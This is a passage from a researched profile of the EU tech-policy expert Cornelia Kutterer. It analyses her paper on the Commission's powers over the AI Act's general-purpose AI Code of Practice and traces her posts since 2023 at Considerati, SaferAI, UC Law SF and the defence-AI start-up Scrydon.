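Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) was less concerned. It acknowledged some gaps but thought existing data protection and competition law gave regulators a good basis, and that they should step in if AI services began to lock up personal data. The two views differ partly on timing. Once a companion has years of data about someone, leaving it is already hard, which supports Kutterer's case for acting earlier.

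### The Commission's powers over the code

In March 2025, Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) argued in *The AI Act's GPAI Code* that unclear wording in the act left the Commission with important policy choices. Both were among the experts still drafting the Code of Practice at the time.

Kutterer and Karathanasis began with whether a code is adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether it covers the act's duties. The two wrote that signatories of an adequate code would enjoy a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume they comply. But Article 53(4) of the act grants that presumption only to providers who follow a harmonised standard, though it lets providers rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance".

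If the code was unfinished by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could choose to write common rules itself. These would apply to every provider, including those that had signed the industry's code.

The Commission could also approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", a phrase the act does not define. When Kutterer and Karathanasis asked what this meant, the Commission said that guidance would follow. They set out two possible readings.

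On the broad reading, general validity makes the code binding on everyone. German labour law similarly lets the state extend a collective agreement to employers that never signed it, so that they cannot undercut those that did. Kutterer knew this mechanism from ULAK, whose holiday scheme binds building firms this way.

On the narrow reading, general validity only means that the code is valid throughout the EU, as under the GDPR. That makes sense for the GDPR because national authorities enforce it, and one authority's approval might not bind the others. The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, so it has less need to extend a code's validity in this way. For this reason, Kutterer and Karathanasis found the narrow reading hard to fit with the rest of the act, though they considered both readings defensible.

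The act's wording supports the narrow reading more than they acknowledged. Under Article 53(4), providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice" must show other adequate means of compliance. That alternative would be unnecessary if approval made the code binding on everyone.

### A provider that refuses to sign

A company that trains a model above the threshold and refuses to sign still has all the act's duties, including assessing and reducing systemic risks.

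On the narrow reading, the company can choose its own methods. It might test the model with its own staff where the code calls for outside assessors, then try to persuade the Commission that this is adequate. If the Commission disagrees and finds an infringement, it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €600 million in this case. Signing the code would not rule out a fine, but the Commission considers commitments under a code when it sets the amount.

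On the broad reading, the company has to follow the code's measures even if it refuses to sign, and using its own staff for assessments would no longer be enough. It could still challenge the Commission in court, because general validity would be granted through an implementing act, which may add detail to a law's duties but may not create new ones. The court would then have to decide whether the law itself already requires outside assessment, which was contested during the drafting.

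Kutterer and Karathanasis favoured the broad reading partly because of such companies. A provider might stay out of the code because it expected regulators to first pursue signatories that broke their promises. Companies that accepted higher standards would then face more scrutiny than those that avoided them. But their solution may make companies less willing to help write a voluntary code, since the Commission could later make it compulsory.

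### Separate codes and voluntary promises

The two authors also proposed splitting the code into three, covering intellectual property, transparency and risk mitigation. Copyright holders could then negotiate about training data without following the debate on dangerous capabilities. Agreement on one subject would not have to wait for the others, and each code could change at its own pace. In support, they cited Article 56(7), which refers to codes in the plural and lets providers of models without systemic risk sign up only to the basic duties.

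Industry wanted the code to add nothing to the act, while civil society groups wanted stronger measures. Kutterer and Karathanasis thought a code could also record good practice and let companies promise more than the law requires, but that companies would stop making such promises if the Commission enforced them like legal duties. They suggested that the Commission rule out enforcing these promises, protect signatories that tried in good faith to keep their commitments, or separate core requirements from aspirations.

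With this protection, however, a company could advertise a safety promise and break it without penalty from the AI Office. Consumer law might still apply. Kutterer and Karathanasis noted in a footnote that the EU directive on unfair commercial practices can be used against firms that break a code they have signed. They also admitted that their proposal did not settle whether outside assessments were optional or already required by law.

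### The code after publication

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, after the act's deadline of 2 May. It is a single code with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, close to the division that Kutterer and Karathanasis had proposed. Their paper is unlikely to be the reason, since the drafting groups already treated risk separately from transparency and copyright, and the next draft came out only four days after it.

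AI Magazine (2025) quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying it was "likely we will sign", and reported Meta's opposition. By August, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The modular approach brought in xAI, which might otherwise have stayed out, but also let it skip the chapters on copyright and transparency, where it has to show compliance in another way.

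On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate, which removed the grounds for common rules. This did not give the code general validity, because the Commission would have to adopt a separate implementing act to do that. Meta was therefore free to use its own methods if it could justify them, like the company on the narrow reading.

The Commission also addressed the worry that signatories would face more scrutiny. In its July 2025 guidelines, it warned that companies that did not sign the code might receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how they complied. The AI Office said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. This resembles the protection Kutterer and Karathanasis had suggested, although it was temporary and covered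 the code's ordinary commitments as well as any extra ones.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine their providers started only a year later. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

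## Which other posts has she held since 2023, and which does she hold now?

After leaving Microsoft in August 2023, Kutterer combined her MIAI fellowship with several other part-time posts. By the end of that year she was running a consultancy's Brussels office and advising an AI safety organisation. In 2024 she began teaching at a law school in San Francisco, and by April 2026 she was also a co-founder of a Belgian software start-up. Most of the starting dates come from the October 2024 CV she gave UC Law SF.

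### Considerati

In December 2023, Kutterer became managing director of the Brussels office of Considerati, a legal and public affairs consultancy that also has offices in Amsterdam and The Hague. The Brussels office opened the same year. A June 2026 entry in Best in Brussels' *Leading Boutiques, Specialists and Start-ups 2026/27* puts the office's staff at six and the whole firm's at 50.

Her CV describes work at the firm on data protection compliance, AI governance and policy advice. When Considerati announced that Anamaria Corca would lead its lobbying team in Brussels, Kutterer said the firm was "equally focused" on building up its legal business in Belgium. She added that it offered clients an "AI gap analysis", which compares what a company does with what the law requires, and supplied interim AI officers, who temporarily take charge of a client's AI compliance.

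Corca is the only colleague who has publicly described Kutterer's role. In Best in Brussels' *Anamaria Corca, EU Public Affairs Lead*, she says she is proud to have supported Kutterer in building the Brussels office. The remark is friendly and comes from a promotional profile, but it supports Kutterer's own account.

Considerati's clients include technology firms, life sciences companies, industry associations, non-profits and government bodies. The directory entry refers readers to the EU's register of lobbyists for details. It is not known which clients Kutterer advised. Considerati describes its advice as objective because the firm is privately owned. Private ownership may keep other companies from influencing the advice, but it does not make the firm neutral, since Considerati also promises to act solely in its clients' interests.

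### SaferAI

Kutterer became a senior adviser to SaferAI the same month she joined Considerati. European Forum Alpbach's *Chloe Touzet* describes SaferAI as an NGO for AI risk management. For an AI developer, risk management means identifying how a model could cause serious harm, judging how likely and severe that harm would be, and adding safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the OECD's *Chloé Touzet*, a biography of SaferAI's head of policy, SaferAI wants policymakers in France, the rest of Europe and beyond to promote these practices for general-purpose AI.

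This overlaps with Kutterer's research on systemic risk. She describes the post only as "AI safety research". By April 2026 her title had changed to senior policy fellow, according to *Cornelia Kutterer, LL.M*, a speaker biography from the legal publisher Lexxion. The new title suggests that she works more on policy than on technical research, but there is no public account of her work for SaferAI.

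### Teaching in San Francisco

In 2024, UC Law SF appointed Kutterer as an adjunct (part-time) professor to teach AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and internal controls that shape how organisations build and use AI.

In April 2024 she earned a professional certificate in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which trains and certifies people who work on privacy and AI compliance. She was already on the advisory board of the IAPP's AI governance center.

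### Scrydon

Scrydon, a start-up in Ghent, sells software for running AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks such as handling a purchase request. Customers can run the software on their own computers, in a cloud service or on a network with no internet connection. Scrydon's *We make your organisation's processes Agentic* also advertises a data analysis platform and "data spaces", where organisations can share data without moving it all to one place.

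The company's main selling point is that European customers keep control of their data and AI. Defence is one of its markets. Scrydon's *Secure AI for Defence* describes agents that run on equipment in the field and analyse drone video. A unit with a poor connection could then send only the findings, which Scrydon claims would cut bandwidth by 99%. It also proposes using AI to summarise captured documents too sensitive for a public cloud and to simulate an opponent in war games. Scrydon's *Resilience & Continuity* offers similar tools to energy companies, for example to predict when equipment in a remote substation will fail.

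Scrydon calls the military applications "proven use cases" on its defence page but gives no customer or test result. It was more cautious in a webinar it held with the IT services firm delaware. The slides, delaware's *Unlocking AI impact in Aerospace & Defence* (2026), label Scrydon's defence ideas "exploration" and ask what it "might" look like to run AI across both public and sensitive networks. The cautious description is easier to believe, because Scrydon has at most ten employees.

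The promise of European control also depends on how a customer installs the software. Scrydon promises on its defence page no reliance on the large American cloud companies, but its home page lists Microsoft's Azure as one place the platform can run. The joint offer with delaware includes other Microsoft products. Customers that choose Azure are still exposed to American warrants for data stored abroad, the problem Kutterer discussed in 2014. They can avoid giving their data to an American provider by running the software on their own computers in Europe.

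As chief legal officer, Kutterer sets up Scrydon's overall AI and data governance, according to Lexxion. At a company like this, that would normally include deciding which data an agent may use, when a person must approve its actions and what records to keep. The webinar slides describe a system that records every action by a person, an agent or other software, which would help an auditor identify who or what caused a mistake.

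The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Scrydon's purely military products would fall outside the law Kutterer researches, so the company's own rules matter more. Its defence page cites NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, accountability and reducing bias. If Scrydon sold the same software to a civilian employer to screen job applicants, the Act would apply, and its high-risk rules might too.

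The company's starting date is less clear. *Scrydon*, an entry in the investor F4 Fund's directory, gives 2026 as the founding year. But part of Scrydon's website was online by 8 January 2026, and that month UC Law SF described Kutterer as chief legal officer of an unnamed technology start-up. If that start-up was Scrydon, as seems likely, the founders had probably started work in 2025, even if they registered the company later.

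F4 Fund and Lexxion both call Kutterer a co-founder of Scrydon. The webinar slides list Nathan Bijnens as "Founder" and do not mention her. Both can be true, since a company can have several founders and Bijnens was the one speaking. But the evidence for her title is weak, because Lexxion's text is probably her own and F4 Fund's entry still has an invitation for the company to claim its profile, so Scrydon may never have checked it.

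### Taking part in the Code of Practice

IAPP's *Cornelia Kutterer, AIGP* lists her as an "independent expert in the GPAI Code of Practice". She was one of about 1,000 participants, who included AI companies, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and other individual experts. The Commission also used "independent experts" for the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the code, but Kutterer was not one of them.

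Four groups did the work. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage it. The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Participants commented on each draft in writing and at meetings, and the chairs and vice-chairs then decided what to change. They completed the final version in July.

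GovAI's page *Markus Anderljung* describes him, its director of policy and research and a vice-chair, as "drafting" the code. Kutterer could argue for a measure but, unlike Anderljung, could not write it into the text. It is not known which groups she joined or which changes she proposed. Her clearest public contribution is her March 2025 paper with Karathanasis on the Commission's powers over the code.

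"Independent" probably meant that she took part as an individual rather than for an organisation. She could still have had a professional interest in the result, since she was then managing director of a consultancy that advised technology companies on regulation, and she also advised SaferAI, which campaigns for better risk management. These interests could conflict, because a company may want lighter duties than a safety organisation does.

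### Expert groups and boards

Kutterer's CV lists five other roles as voluntary. The earliest began in March 2023, when she joined an OECD expert group on AI risk while still at Microsoft. Such groups advise the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes guidance on AI but cannot impose rules on companies. The OECD classifies her as a business representative, although it gives her title as research fellow in Grenoble. The classification may date from her time at Microsoft, but it would also fit her work for Considerati and Scrydon.

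She joined the board of the IAPP's AI governance center in May 2023. In her biography, IAPP first listed her term as 2023–2024 and later changed it to 2023–2026, so it seems to have extended her appointment. She also spoke at three IAPP conferences about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) from the perspective of European law, the use of insurance in managing AI risks, and the assessments the AI Act requires.

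In June 2023 she became a fellow of the Future of Privacy Forum, the Washington think tank. That October she joined the management board of DICOPO, the Centre of Digital Constitutionalism and Policy. Digital constitutionalism is the study of how principles such as fundamental rights and limits on power should apply to technology companies and to governments that use technology.

Her fifth voluntary role, from June 2024, was as a participant in AI safety benchmarking at MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems. Five months earlier, in her paper on foundation models, she had criticised such tests as expensive and open to dispute. MLCommons gave her a chance to help improve them, though her CV does not describe what she contributed.

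### Her current titles

Sources disagree most about Kutterer's role at Considerati. IAPP still listed her as its managing director in December 2025, but a month later UC Law SF called her a senior adviser to the firm. In July 2026, the heading of Best in Brussels' *Cornelia Kutterer, Senior Adviser* also gave her title as senior adviser, but the text below it still began "I am Managing Director".

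She had most likely stepped back to an advisory role by January 2026. Organisations often leave old biographies online. Lexxion, for example, still had one in August 2026 that listed her as managing director, four months after it had introduced her as Scrydon's chief legal officer. In the June 2026 directory entry, Considerati names Bart Pegge as managing director and Corca as head of its EU practice. It is unclear from the entry whether Pegge runs the Brussels office or the whole firm, so he may not have taken over Kutterer's post directly. But the entry lists only Corca and Pegge as client contacts, which would be odd if Kutterer still ran the office.

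Considerati's announcement of Corca's appointment, still online at the job site EuroBrussels, calls Kutterer "Managing Director Brussels". It is no evidence that Kutterer still held the post in 2026, because it is undated and probably comes from 2024 or 2025. In it, Corca says that the firm has been advising technology companies for over 15 years, while the June 2026 entry gives over 18 years for its work with clients. Corca also says that public affairs has been her passion for 20 years, and elsewhere she traces her interest in lobbying groups to 2004, which suggests a date of about 2024.

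No source from September 2026 or later confirms any of her roles. The table gives the last known position for each.

| Role | Held since | Latest dated source |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founder and chief legal officer, Scrydon | Probably January 2026 or earlier | Lexxion, April 2026 |
| Senior adviser, Considerati | January 2026 or earlier; managing director from December 2023 | Best in Brussels, July 2026 |
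| Senior policy fellow, SaferAI | April 2026 or earlier; senior adviser from December 2023 | Lexxion, April 2026 |
| Adjunct professor, UC Law SF | 2024 | Lexxion, April 2026 |
| Senior research fellow, MIAI | June 2023 | OECD, June 2026 |
| Member, OECD expert group on AI risk | March 2023 | OECD, June 2026 |
| Board member, IAPP AI governance center | May 2023; term listed to 2026 | Lexxion, April 2026 |
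| Senior fellow, Future of Privacy Forum | June 2023 | Future of Privacy Forum, August 2026 |
| Board member, DICOPO | October 2023 | IAPP, December 2025 |
| Participant, MLCommons | June 2024 | UC Law SF, October 2024 |

The most recent listing may be out of date. In August 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum still listed Kutterer as a senior fellow, but its biography described her 15 years at Microsoft as the past 15 years and mentioned neither Considerati nor Scrydon. The listing shows that the think tank had kept her on its website, but not that she was still active there.
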